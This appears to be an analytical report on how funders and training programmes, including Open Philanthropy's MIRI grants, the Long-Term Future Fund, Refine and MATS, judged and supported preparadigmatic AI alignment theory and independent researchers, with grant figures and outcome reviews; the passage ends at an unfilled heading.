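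Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year, but planned a deeper reassessment after two. To get more money then, the institute would probably have to give outsiders a stronger, easier-to-evaluate case for its theoretical work, produce impressive results from its newer machine learning agenda, or have some other kind of positive impact.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In 2017, before the renewal, Dewey gave his own view of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the kind of theory in the five papers. He thought it had about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers to build aligned systems, assuming that it reached maturity and little other alignment work took place. Other approaches might succeed without it, so he lowered his estimate to around 10%. This was enough for him to want some of the work to continue, particularly since others were unlikely to fund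 it. He wanted enough of it for researchers to find out whether it was more important than it seemed, and thought that MIRI was already about the right size for that.

Dewey also considered whether AI researchers might be overlooking good work by MIRI. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in the philosophical study of rational choice, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, so good work by MIRI could go unrecognised. But his view of that advance rested mainly on conversations with a few philosophers who had studied it seriously, and he knew of no similar experts who could vouch for MIRI's work on AI.

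Later that year, Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of logical induction, the result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016, from a machine learning researcher. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewer cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of its close advisors also considered the person's research outstanding. It had not previously found anyone as qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. In October it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

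Open Philanthropy said the review added significantly to its earlier case, but that it would not generally have made such a grant because of the review alone. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, since it had by then made several more grants in the area. On balance, its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical. The review mainly strengthened the claim that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. One admirer is better evidence for that than for the stronger claim that the research is probably good. How much better depends on how many people the funder consulted, because almost any serious research programme will find an admirer if enough people read it. Open Philanthropy's account does not give the number.

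Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that a further increase would depend on whether Open Philanthropy thought the extra spending valuable enough, and on whether MIRI could raise at least half its budget elsewhere. This rule makes a grant depend partly on other donors' judgement, which is a weak check if those donors rely on the same few experts or on Open Philanthropy itself.

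Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a supplementary grant in 2019. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and the funder's view of the basic arguments for and against MIRI had changed little.

| Grant | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
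| 2019, in addition to the 2017 grant | $2,652,500 | 2 years | about $1,326,000 |

Critics and defenders of the 2017 grant described the increase very differently. One critic put it at "more than 7 times", because the 2017 total was 7.5 times the 2016 total. But the 2016 grant covered one year and the 2017 grant covered three, so MIRI's yearly income from Open Philanthropy rose to 2.5 times its previous level. The yearly rate is the better measure of how much research the money could support at once, but the total also matters if the evidence is thin, because Open Philanthropy committed that much before its next decision.

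### Dunja and Benito

In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* (2018), Dunja, a philosopher of science who studies how funders choose research projects, complained that the larger grant had a much shorter public justification than the smaller one. When she wrote to Open Philanthropy to ask for its criteria, it answered that it had relied largely on the expert reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's identity. She also pointed out that no peer-reviewed journal had published the logical induction paper and MIRI's website listed no journal articles since 2015.

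Dunja accepted for the sake of argument that AI risk deserved funding, but asked whether MIRI was the best group to receive it. She wanted Open Philanthropy to issue an open call with precise questions and have a panel of experts compare the applicants and their methods. In the discussion that followed, she added that a funder could pay a team for an initial period and renew the grant if the team met agreed milestones, or divide the money between two groups.

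She compared MIRI's $3.75 million with the European Research Council's starting grants, which are worth about €1.5 million and, by her account, usually support a team of five for five years. MIRI's grant was more than three times as large per year, so comparing totals understated the difference. But the money covered about half the budget of a whole institute, so a grant for one academic team may not be the right comparison.

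Ben Pace, who signed as Benito, defended the decision. He thought Open Philanthropy would have wanted a panel of experts for an ordinary machine learning topic, but it was trying to build a new field for which no relevant class of experts existed, since machine learning researchers were better at judging whether a technique would be practical in the near term. He described the field as being at a "pre-paradigmatic stage" because researchers did not agree on what alignment work should look like and had not formally specified its questions. He agreed that precise questions and five-year goals would be excellent to have, but thought they were very hard to write. Yudkowsky had needed three years of writing to convey some of his core intuitions to only a small set of people.

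Pace had another objection to an open call, unrelated to paradigms. He thought that if Open Philanthropy advertised a large sum for alignment research, many existing teams would argue that their current work already qualified. They would adopt the new vocabulary and make the intended field harder to build. He preferred long conversations with a few promising groups, so that they understood what the funder wanted.

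Dunja replied that even Kuhn would not accept that a field without a paradigm has no standards. Scientists in rival schools still share epistemic values, though they may interpret them differently, and a panel can apply those values to a new proposal. Applicants should at least state and defend their own standards. Otherwise "pseudo-scientific crackpots" could ask for money by saying their agenda was preparadigmatic too. She gave the example of continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912. She argued that his contemporaries were wrong to dismiss the idea because anyone could have seen that it was worth pursuing despite its problems.

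### Who was right?

The 2016 review had already tested some of these claims. The twelve reviewers Open Philanthropy consulted found gaps in a proof, recognised a difficult achievement and gave reasons for thinking a result unimportant. Pace was therefore wrong if he meant that no outsiders could usefully assess MIRI. His argument is stronger as a claim about judging importance, because the reviewers were divided or unsure about that, and more reviewers of the same kind might have been too. Research on how well panels choose projects is also relevant, but neither of them discussed any in detail.

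MIRI's own plans are evidence against the claim that nobody could write precise questions. In 2016 it told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, and anyone who offers a prize has to say what would win it. An open call on logical uncertainty was therefore feasible, though it could not have shown the funder whether logical uncertainty was the right problem. A call limited to problems that people can already state would also have missed the kind of work that Yudkowsky valued most, which was turning a vague worry into a problem that others can see is open.

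Pace never gave a satisfactory answer to the point about crackpots. He trusted Open Philanthropy because of its hiring, its earlier research and its willingness to admit mistakes, and he thought MIRI had a good record of careful thinking about advanced AI. Those may be good reasons to back MIRI over a crackpot, but they concern reputation and judgement and don't depend on the lack of a paradigm. The anonymous reviews contain a better answer. Independent experts had found most of MIRI's work clear and technically competent, which an ordinary crackpot's papers would not be. But anyone who gives that answer must concede Dunja's point that some shared standards still exist.

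Her example of Wegener supports her argument less than she supposed. If his contemporaries wrongly dismissed continental drift, a panel drawn from them might have refused him a grant. Shared values are not enough if experts apply them badly to an unfamiliar idea, and a funder has to choose its panel without hindsight. In her reply to Pace, she also did not answer his point about teams relabelling their work, though a panel with good judgement might have caught some of that relabelling.

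Dunja had the stronger argument about openness. Pace replied that the 2016 write-up already contained nearly all the reasons for the 2017 grant, so the shorter 2017 write-up only had to explain what had changed. But the change was the positive review, which the public could not read. Open Philanthropy had published anonymous reviews a year earlier. If this reviewer would not allow that, Open Philanthropy could have asked a second expert to assess logical induction in public. Openness is more important when a field lacks a paradigm, because readers who cannot rely on common standards need to see the reasons behind a verdict.

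### What became of the theoretical programme

In May 2016, before the first grant, MIRI announced a second research agenda, on designing safe systems developed from existing machine learning methods, to pursue alongside Agent Foundations. Open Philanthropy thought it might come to value the new agenda more than the old one, but doubted that MIRI would have much of an advantage in work closer to standard machine learning. The 2019 grant was for general support, and MIRI planned to spend it on alignment research, workshops for computer scientists, internships and a summer fellows programme.

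Open Philanthropy's support continued to grow in 2020, when it recommended another $7,703,750 for MIRI, bringing the four general grants to about $14.6 million. This total is far more than the $3 million over two years that it had refused in 2016, although it covers a longer period. Open Philanthropy had asked in 2016 for a case that was easier to evaluate, but the accounts of the 2017 and 2019 grants included no new public technical review.

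MIRI seems to have changed direction later. One participant in an online discussion of its plans said it had moved away from its strategy for Agent Foundations, and a critic of Open Philanthropy listed MIRI among the organisations that could no longer get the funder's money. These were passing remarks, and they don't establish when or why either change happened. A change of strategy would not in itself show that the sceptical reviewers of 2016 were right, since an institute can abandon sound theoretical work because it expects to run out of time.

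## How did the Long-Term Future Fund choose independent researchers, and what did they produce?

Open Philanthropy could spend months on MIRI, a single institute with finished papers, but the Long-Term Future Fund had to decide whether to fund people who wanted tens of thousands of dollars and might have finished nothing yet. In *May 2021* (2021), the fund's report on one round of grants, guest manager Ozzie Gooen guessed that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate. Daniel Dewey had spent about ten times as long trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

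### Small grants and part-time managers

Nick Beckstead, who led the MIRI investigation, also ran the fund's first two rounds, when most grants went to established organisations. The next managers, who included Oliver Habryka, made more grants and generally more speculative ones, according to Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a set of short write-ups from November 2019, Habryka wrote that the fund kept to small grants because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund concentrated on larger grants to organisations, so many of the neglected opportunities were small and early. He wanted the fund to support larger projects in their early stages, until they had achieved enough for bigger funders to evaluate them more easily.

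This plan depends on projects becoming easier to judge over time. That is likely for an organisation that runs courses, but Open Philanthropy still found MIRI hard to assess after MIRI had published theory for years.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers at first considered applications in batches. The fund's report *April 2019* (2019) describes a mixture of independent voting and discussion, which led to 21 grants worth $875,150. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a discussion of the August 2019 round, one manager explained that each manager entered a vote and a suggested sum in a shared spreadsheet, and that any of them could veto a grant. A veto makes it harder to fund a proposal that only one manager understands, unless the others are willing to defer. By the time of the report *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), the fund accepted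 applications at any time. The managers also had other work. Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, worked for Open Philanthropy, and Evan Hubinger was a researcher at MIRI.

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, averaging about $37,000, from January 2022 to April 2023. It accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those it fully evaluated, which implies that it rejected about a quarter without a full evaluation. These figures also cover biosecurity, forecasting, doctoral study and much else, so they don't show the acceptance rate for conceptual research.

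The acceptance rate also depended on how much money the fund had. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while donations to the wider cause fell. The managers raised their standard for funding at the end of 2022 and calculated that they would have refused 28% of that year's earlier grants under the new standard. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so researchers who hoped the fund would be a separate source of support were still partly relying on Open Philanthropy.

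One manager wrote in a comment on *long term future fund april 2023 grant recommendations* that, for marginal decisions, comparing grants directly was more common than estimating cost-effectiveness. The manager had a rough idea of a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making, and asked whether a proposal that cost five times as much was better than five breakeven grants. This method is quick, but comparing, say, a theory of abstraction with a podcast still depends entirely on the manager's judgement.

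### Three routes to a grant

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth summarises a rough model he got from Habryka of how people obtained money for alignment research. The fund did not endorse his summary. According to it, an applicant usually needed one of the following:

1. an application that clearly shows an understanding of the alignment problem and a genuine research strategy;
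2. a reference from someone the managers know and trust;
3. public writing, such as posts on the forum LessWrong, that shows the same understanding and strategy.

In a field with accepted standards, a manager could rely on journal publications or results on a recognised problem. When an application succeeds by itself, the manager relies on their own understanding of it instead. Wentworth says this is rare, partly because people write as they would for an academic funder. Habryka wished they would write as if they were emailing him about their plans. Wentworth's applications took him about a day each, and decisions came in about a month. Researchers disagree about what the alignment problem is, so someone who frames it in a new way may seem not to have understood it. Wentworth thought the managers cared more about a plausible path to usefulness than about agreement with their own positions.

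A reference lets the manager rely on someone else's judgement, sometimes indirectly. Habryka recommended Joe Collman's first grant, $10,000 in 2019 to study a safety method called debate, mostly on the basis of referrals and testimonials. Collman would work under the guidance of the researcher David Krueger, whom Habryka trusted largely because Krueger had worked with other people Habryka trusted. This is a sensible way to save time if the people ultimately relied on can tell good work from bad. But it favours applicants whom established researchers already know, while Wentworth's case for independence requires people who are not committed to those researchers' strategies.

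Public writing is a partial substitute for peer review, since other researchers can object to a post and a manager can read the objections. Wentworth expected most newcomers to get in this way, but it had not been the usual way in 2019. In the discussion of the August 2019 round, a reader noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers with recent grants had little or no presence online, and listed five people who seemed more exciting to him or her, including Wentworth. A manager replied that he would like to fund active contributors but few had applied, and that some grantees had come through Alex Zhu's networking. Another participant thought that people known from private retreats or visits to research institutes were on average better than people known from their posts.

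One of the five, who was preparing an application and had no references, wanted the fund to expect more public work. This person thought that success in other technical research was a poorer guide to success in alignment research because of the latter's "pre-paradigmatic nature", so researchers who had not yet done good alignment work should have to show some. On this view, the lack of a paradigm is a reason to ask for more evidence. The managers did give some weight to achievements in other fields, such as Adam Shimi's publications in distributed computing.

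### Wentworth, Turner and Kosoy

Wentworth received his first grant in the next round, in November 2019. It gave him $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Habryka wrote little about the theory when he explained the grant. Wentworth had proposed research directions that excited people at a MIRI summer programme, several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials, and leading researchers had responded well to his posts. Wentworth had two of the three qualifications in Habryka's model.

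In 2021 Wentworth received $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the concepts people use describe such natural features of the world that a trained AI model would probably use similar concepts. If the hypothesis is true, a model would have some chance of ending up aligned more or less by default. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score. Hubinger, who explained the grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report, found the work very exciting, though he did not expect it to change his mind much about alignment by default. He would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't liked the project, because he thought researchers who had done good work should get "a sort of tenure" and pursue what excited them.

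Hubinger also cited the approval of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, and argued that MIRI researchers were a good group to ask about agent foundations. They were probably the people best able to follow the work, but they were also more likely than others to share its assumptions, as members of one of Kuhn's schools would be. Their approval is good evidence that Wentworth's research was competent by the standards of agent foundations, but weaker evidence that agent foundations is worth funding. In September 2022 the fund awarded Wentworth another $180,000 for a year's research on applications of natural abstraction.

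The grants to Alex Turner are better evidence on that second point, because Habryka, the manager responsible for them, doubted the research. Turner first applied for money to study impact measures, which are ways of getting an AI system to avoid large side effects. In 2019 Habryka thought this was very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on the core problems, and other researchers he consulted agreed. But he was impressed that Turner had read many mathematics textbooks, asked publicly for feedback and quickly made new contributions. Even so, Habryka would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of that size, without the enthusiasm of other researchers he trusted.

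Turner received four grants of about $30,000 each from 2019 to 2022. In early 2023 the fund gave $115,411 to a team he led and approved $220,000 for a year of his own research. He was a PhD student for part of this time and later held a research fellowship, so he was not always independent of an institution. By 2023, Habryka still disagreed strongly with most of Turner's research directions, yet in the report by Bergal and colleagues he called the grants to Turner "probably among the best" the fund had made in recent years. Turner had found more in an approach than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed his own view had been at least partly wrong. His one serious regret was that the formal, academic presentation of Turner's theorems about when AI systems would seek power led people to read too much into them.

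Habryka gave a further reason in 2020, when he was still sceptical. He thought it generally more valuable to pursue a promising approach that many people doubted than one already known to be good, because someone else would probably take up the good one. This argument supports funding unpopular work only if the work is promising. Plenty of approaches are unpopular because they are bad, and Habryka relied on other researchers to tell him that this one was not.

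Habryka relied almost entirely on others when assessing Vanessa Kosoy, whose research approaches alignment through the mathematical theory of learning. Her $100,000 grant covered half her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. Habryka had engaged relatively little with her central agenda, which was technically dense, and he had not found anyone else who could explain it to him fairly simply. He had positive references, and her contributions to other discussions suggested a deep understanding of alignment. His best guess was that the research would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions, and so help others choose between approaches, but he did not particularly trust this prediction.

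The fund's reasons thus concern people more than projects. This suits exploratory work, because a researcher with "tenure" can change the question without having to persuade the manager again. But it doesn't help people who have not yet shown anyone good work, including most of the newcomers who are supposed to supply new frames.

### Did the managers appeal to the lack of a paradigm?

Habryka did so explicitly when he explained a grant of $80,000 to Logan Strohl in 2021. Strohl had previously worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The new project was meant to help researchers in alignment and "related pre-paradigmatic fields" make progress on philosophically confusing questions. Strohl's method, called naturalism, uses patient observation to build new concepts where existing ones mislead people. Habryka thought the project would very likely produce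 little of value, but had some chance of helping many future alignment researchers in a way few other projects could.

Habryka also wrote that the field needed ways to approach ill-defined questions substantially more than it needed extra people. New researchers were struggling to find any area where they could contribute, and most people in the field had trouble building on one another's work. This complicates the argument that a field without a paradigm should fund many people to explore, since Habryka draws almost the opposite conclusion from the lack of a paradigm. If he was right, funding fifty new researchers might not produce fifty useful lines of research until somebody had worked out how to think about such problems. The fund still went on paying new researchers, and gave Strohl another $80,000 in 2022.

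Other managers made similar arguments without mentioning a paradigm. Before Shimi ran Refine, Adam Gleave recommended giving him $60,000, partly so that he could try to formalise what it means for a system to be directed at a goal. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted, but he thought the attempts were still worth funding because they would expose hidden assumptions and eventually lead to a better classification.

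### Reservations about working alone

Several managers had more reservations about independent research than the number of their grants might suggest. Gleave applied "a fairly high bar" to people who wanted to do it long-term, because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi met that bar partly because he had a PhD, spoke to Hubinger for about an hour a week and hoped to join an organisation once the pandemic made that easier. Gleave saw Hubinger's mentorship as a safeguard that provided accountability and an independent perspective, though Shimi later argued that mentors pass on their assumptions along with their knowledge.

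Thomas Larsen, another manager, told the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom to apply for jobs at AI safety organisations, since he thought people generally got more done there. He still recommended granting Bloom $50,000, because the jobs were competitive and Bloom would probably not get one. Daniel Eth worried that independent researchers could drift from a field's real concerns, get too little feedback and fail to attract readers even when their work was good, and he suggested that they share more unfinished work. These managers treated independent research as a reasonable second choice for a capable person with no suitable job, and none of them claimed that it made people more original.

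Habryka's rule for stipends was to start from what a person could earn in industry and take off 30%, though he thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees to cover costs such as insurance. He wanted to pay enough that talented people would not all go into industry, but not so much that the fund attracted people who expected little supervision and thought they could get away with little visible progress. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and money for such projects became scarce, he was unsure whether the fund should pay less.

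Renewal applications let the managers check what earlier grants had produced. When Collman applied again in 2021, Gleave found that he had identified a new problem with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Collman had also devised a variant that looked promising, but there was no detailed write-up for Gleave to assess. According to Bergal and colleagues, Gleave would usually have wanted a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding. He still recommended $35,000, Collman's third grant, because high-risk research may not yield results immediately, but said that he would give concrete output more weight next time.

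### What Sempere found

At Gooen's suggestion, Nuño Sempere reviewed the outcomes of the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each one on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged the outcomes largely on his own. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest.

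| Sempere's category | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

By this count 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40% but does not say how he reached it. The largest uncertainty is the six grants in the last category, which received more money than any other category. If all six succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Sempere at first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found that a few people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret.

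Sempere found a 30 to 40% rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. The rate can't show whether it was, because the success of a fund that backs unlikely projects depends on how good its few best results are, which his categories don't measure. He also found that people with experience of the kind of work they proposed did significantly better, which suggested to him that people might work unpaid first and get a grant once they had shown they could do the work. He noted that this has drawbacks, including that it would exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid.

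The results contain almost no information about conceptual research in particular. Sempere kept all but two of his assessments of individual grantees private, because they were speculative and might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. The two he published as examples covered Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment and whose average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, and a community centre in Moscow. Turner's first grant was in the April 2019 round, but the public version does not show whether or how Sempere rated it.

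### Judging theory afterwards

Even a much longer study would have had trouble judging a grant like Kosoy's. An evaluator can find out whether a theorist wrote anything, whether the proofs are correct and whether other researchers used the ideas. The first check alone would be enough to classify some of Sempere's six unknown cases. But a theory can attract followers within one school and still be useless for aligning an AI system. Experts who disagree about whether agent foundations matters will probably also disagree about whether a paper in the field was a success. Sempere's categories also compare each result with what someone expected, so the same modest paper could be rated a success or a disappointment depending on who set the expectation.

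This problem is smaller when a sceptic changes his mind. Habryka wrote down his doubts about Turner in 2019 and reported in later years that the work had partly changed his view. This is stronger evidence for a donor than an admirer's approval would have been. Still, Habryka was judging grants that he had recommended, and he may have been more likely to remember sceptics who changed their minds than those who did not.

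The fund's numerical ratings of applications would also allow a more systematic test. Under the higher bar of late 2022, its managers would have turned down 28% of the grants they had already made that year. Assessors who did not know the ratings could compare what those grantees produced with what higher-rated grantees produced. If the higher-rated grantees did better, that would support the managers' ability to pick productive researchers, though it would not show whether the theories were worth producing. Finding no difference would suggest that the managers' judgement added little, at least among applications they were willing to fund.

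### The Transformative AI Fund

In 2026 the managers decided to step back. They closed the fund rather than hand it to successors because they believed donors had trusted them personally to use the money as intended. Some of them plan to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. A theorist they already know may therefore still be able to apply to the same people.

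The Long-Term Future Fund's successor is the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin with a full-time team. EA Funds describes its money as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", and expects most grants to return little or nothing while an occasional great success makes up for the rest. Grants will typically be below $150,000. Because the team and scope have changed, Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* does not treat its earlier evaluation of the old fund as a guide to the new fund.

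Individuals can still apply at any time, and technical AI safety is one of the new fund's main areas, so theory by independent researchers remains eligible. But EA Funds does not single out conceptual research in the announcement, and its argument for early funding is not based on the lack of a paradigm. It expects a great deal of new money for AI safety and thinks the field has too few organisations to spend it. It says there are already many ways to find and develop people and far fewer to help them start organisations. It also argues that open applications turn up projects "nobody thought to ask for", which would apply to a theorist with an unusual idea. The fund began with about $1 million, enough for 27 grants of the average size its predecessor made in 2022 and early 2023. Someone working alone on a question such as what an agent is will compete for those grants with the founders the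 fund most hopes to attract.

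## Have training programmes produced researchers with new research directions?

EA Funds thinks the field already has many ways to find and develop people. Most alignment training takes the form of an apprenticeship, in which an established researcher offers a topic, chooses among the applicants and supervises them for a few months. An incubator helps participants develop their own topics. The argument for funding new frames mainly supports incubators, because an apprentice who does what the mentor hoped will extend an existing direction. But an incubator takes a bigger risk on each participant, who may spend the whole programme on an idea that produces nothing useful.

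### Refine

Adam Shimi started Refine because he knew of no programme specifically for new independent conceptual researchers. Conjecture hosted it in London in 2022. Refine offered four or five fellows three months in Conjecture's office, with free travel and housing and a stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax. Stipends for five fellows would total about $45,000, not much more than the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant, although housing, travel and staff time would have added a good deal to the cost.

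Fellows did not have to work on Conjecture's agendas or collaborate with it afterwards, and Shimi wanted ideas that would not have occurred to him. He planned for them to spend the first month comparing existing approaches and the assumptions behind them. In the remaining two months, they would come up with research bets, meaning directions with an uncertain chance of success, then test them and change or drop the ones that failed. Ideally, each fellow would leave with a bet worth another six months of work, and with help applying for a grant to pursue it.

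Refine aimed to produce more conceptual researchers like John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, with "their own radically different agendas". A few weeks after the first cohort finished, Shimi reported its results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, but neither bet was radically different from established approaches, and a third was still developing a bet. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping the field grow rather than doing research in it), and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 and said the pilot had failed by its original measure.

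Shimi was pleased with Refine's other results, which an ordinary training programme could have called a success. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They posted about 25 pieces on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end, though he adds in a footnote that he also received negative feedback and that some participants already worked in alignment. He expected most, if not all, of the participants to make relevant contributions to the field.

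### Shimi's explanations

Shimi blamed the result partly on where he had advertised. He used websites and chat groups of the rationalist community and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance that a linguist or a sociologist would have applied. Refine was a poor test of the idea that outsiders with unusual knowledge find new frames, because it recruited from the same communities as the rest of the field.

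He also thought he should have selected harder for four traits: wanting to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, tolerating the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these, but each had at least one to improve. This explanation is in tension with the previous one, because few linguists already want to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, so selecting for that trait will be harder if a programme recruits more widely.

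Shimi's remaining explanation was the programme itself. He and the fellows had mostly discussed two of his ideas, and he had given feedback on theirs. He now thought the programme should have begun with a tour of the state of the art, explicit exercises, and an early effort to find holes in models of alignment. These changes would probably have helped participants produce competent work sooner. It is less clear that they would have made participants more original, since Shimi had warned when he announced Refine that familiarity with the field can limit which ideas seem to make sense.

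By the end, Shimi also doubted the goal of creating new researchers and directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what would actually solve alignment, to the people who come next. He thought this might be the right choice if there were plenty of time, or if he had no plan of his own. But he had one, which he was pursuing with his epistemology team at Conjecture, and he considered himself worse at field-building than most of the field-builders he knew. He planned no second cohort. These are good reasons for Shimi to change jobs, but weaker reasons for a funder to stop paying for incubators, since someone else could run one.

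### How much can five people show?

If each participant in Refine had a 10% chance of meeting the target, all five would miss it 59% of the time. With a 20% chance each, that falls to 33%. A result this bad would happen less than one time in twenty only if each participant's chance were above about 45%.

Founders of new agendas are also rare in the field as a whole. The training programme MATS estimated in its report on the winter of 2023–24 that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers. Even if 25 of them had founded their own agenda, which is a guess, that would be only 5%. If each participant in a programme had the same 5% chance, a cohort of five would produce no founders 77% of the time. Refine's result is therefore evidence that three months won't usually turn a promising person into a researcher like Kosoy, but it is only weak evidence against an incubator that expects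 one success in every twenty or fifty participants. At one in fifty, an organiser would need 149 participants, or thirty cohorts of Refine's size, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Shimi judged the participants within weeks, although Wentworth thought that most newcomers need about five years and Refine's own plan allowed for six more months of work on each bet. Shimi was the only judge, and he published no test for what counts as "radically different". His verdict is more credible than most self-assessments because he had reason to be generous, but another researcher might have classed one of the two bets as new, or might later have come to see the unfinished one as new.

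### Theory at MATS

MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is the apprenticeship programme that Shimi compared to an accelerated PhD. It currently lasts ten weeks, and most of its fellows work in Berkeley under a mentor. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, explains this design by saying that producing a researcher takes a long time, many drop out, and the process often depends on scarce mentors who pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. This reasoning applies especially to theory.

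MATS chooses its mentors first and then lets them choose scholars. It wants a "diverse portfolio of research bets", and one question it asks about a potential mentor is whether their agenda could "catalyze a paradigm shift, if necessary". This applies the argument for many bets to mentors instead of newcomers. Selecting mentors is easier because they have records that experts can discuss. But the variety of a cohort depends on the variety of its mentors, and someone with a new way of framing the problem usually has to find a mentor who will tolerate it.

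Theory has been a minor part of the programme in recent years. Kosoy was among the mentors in the winter of 2023–24, when 63 scholars took part, but 52% of the scholars' presentations featured interpretability. MATS decided this was too much, and by the winter 2025 cohort of about 80 scholars, it had reduced the share of interpretability and increased the shares of evaluations and of oversight and control, which are also mostly empirical. Kidd pointed out in 2024 that MATS had also supported Wentworth's research and work on cooperation between AI systems. He said agent foundations was particularly short of good mentors and invited experienced researchers to get in touch.

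Theory is one of seven tracks at MATS in autumn 2026. MATS says the track is needed because experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems, and because foundations in mathematics and philosophy will matter when AI systems are much more capable. It wants people willing to work on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work". This is close to the case for funding a search for frames, though MATS does not use the word "preparadigmatic" here. The track is much broader than agent foundations. Abram Demski offers a stream on when one reasoning process should come to trust another, and the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, wants mathematicians to help explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. Other streams cover the theory of deep learning, how groups of agents model and threaten one another, and the moral status of AI systems.

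How much freedom fellows have depends on the stream. Demski discusses his current research with them and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. The Alignment Research Center considers both its own research goals and the fellow's preferences. The stream on moral status asks for applicants who already have ideas about the subject, which makes it closer to an incubator. MATS expects all theory fellows, like those in its empirical track, to produce something concrete by the end, such as a paper or a formal result. It acknowledges that theory usually takes longer and expects many fellows to keep refining their results afterwards. A fellow who spent the ten weeks discovering that a promising definition was useless would have learned something important, but would need to write it up to have something concrete to show.

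### Leventov's open letter

In 2023, Roman Leventov wrote an open letter to the organisers of SERI MATS, arguing that independent alignment researchers need to be exceptionally good at the philosophy of science. His reasons included that the field is preparadigmatic, that alignment involves ethics as well as science, and that independent researchers usually can't correct their mistakes through quick experiments as people at AI companies can. University students pick up good judgement about research from their supervisors over several years, but MATS scholars have a few months with a mentor, so Leventov wanted the programme to teach methodology through seminars. He had found only two sessions in the previous cohort's programme that came near the subject, a debate on how much to invest in interpretability and a seminar on technical writing.

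Kidd replied that MATS had already run workshops and given scholars individual help on research strategy that winter, and that it planned workshops on "originality" for the summer. Leventov answered that MATS seemed to be doing most of what he wanted, though outsiders could not see it. They disagreed more about how much originality the field needs. Leventov wanted most people to work on existing theories of alignment. Kidd said MATS did not try to maximise originality, but he thought there was some chance alignment needs radically new paradigms.

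Another participant objected that Leventov was judging MATS as an incubator for independent researchers, when part of its purpose was to supply people to organisations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic. Kidd said that not all alumni join existing alignment organisations straight away, and that some return to academia or do independent research. Leventov conceded that the philosophy of science matters less to people who join a team with a clear agenda, but replied that preparing employees for AI companies was clearly not the programme's only purpose.

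Wentworth's guide to independent research used the lack of a paradigm to encourage people to work independently, while Leventov's letter used it to ask for better preparation before they do. Both can be right, but a funder who accepts Leventov's point should expect to pay for training as well as salaries.

Seminars may be a weak way to provide that training, though. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues) reports that scholars valued seminars less when MATS made them compulsory. When they were optional, attendance fell during the programme as scholars gave more time to their projects. People with ten weeks to impress a mentor and produce a paper have little reason to spend an afternoon on the philosophy of science, even if it would make them better researchers five years later.

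### Where alumni went

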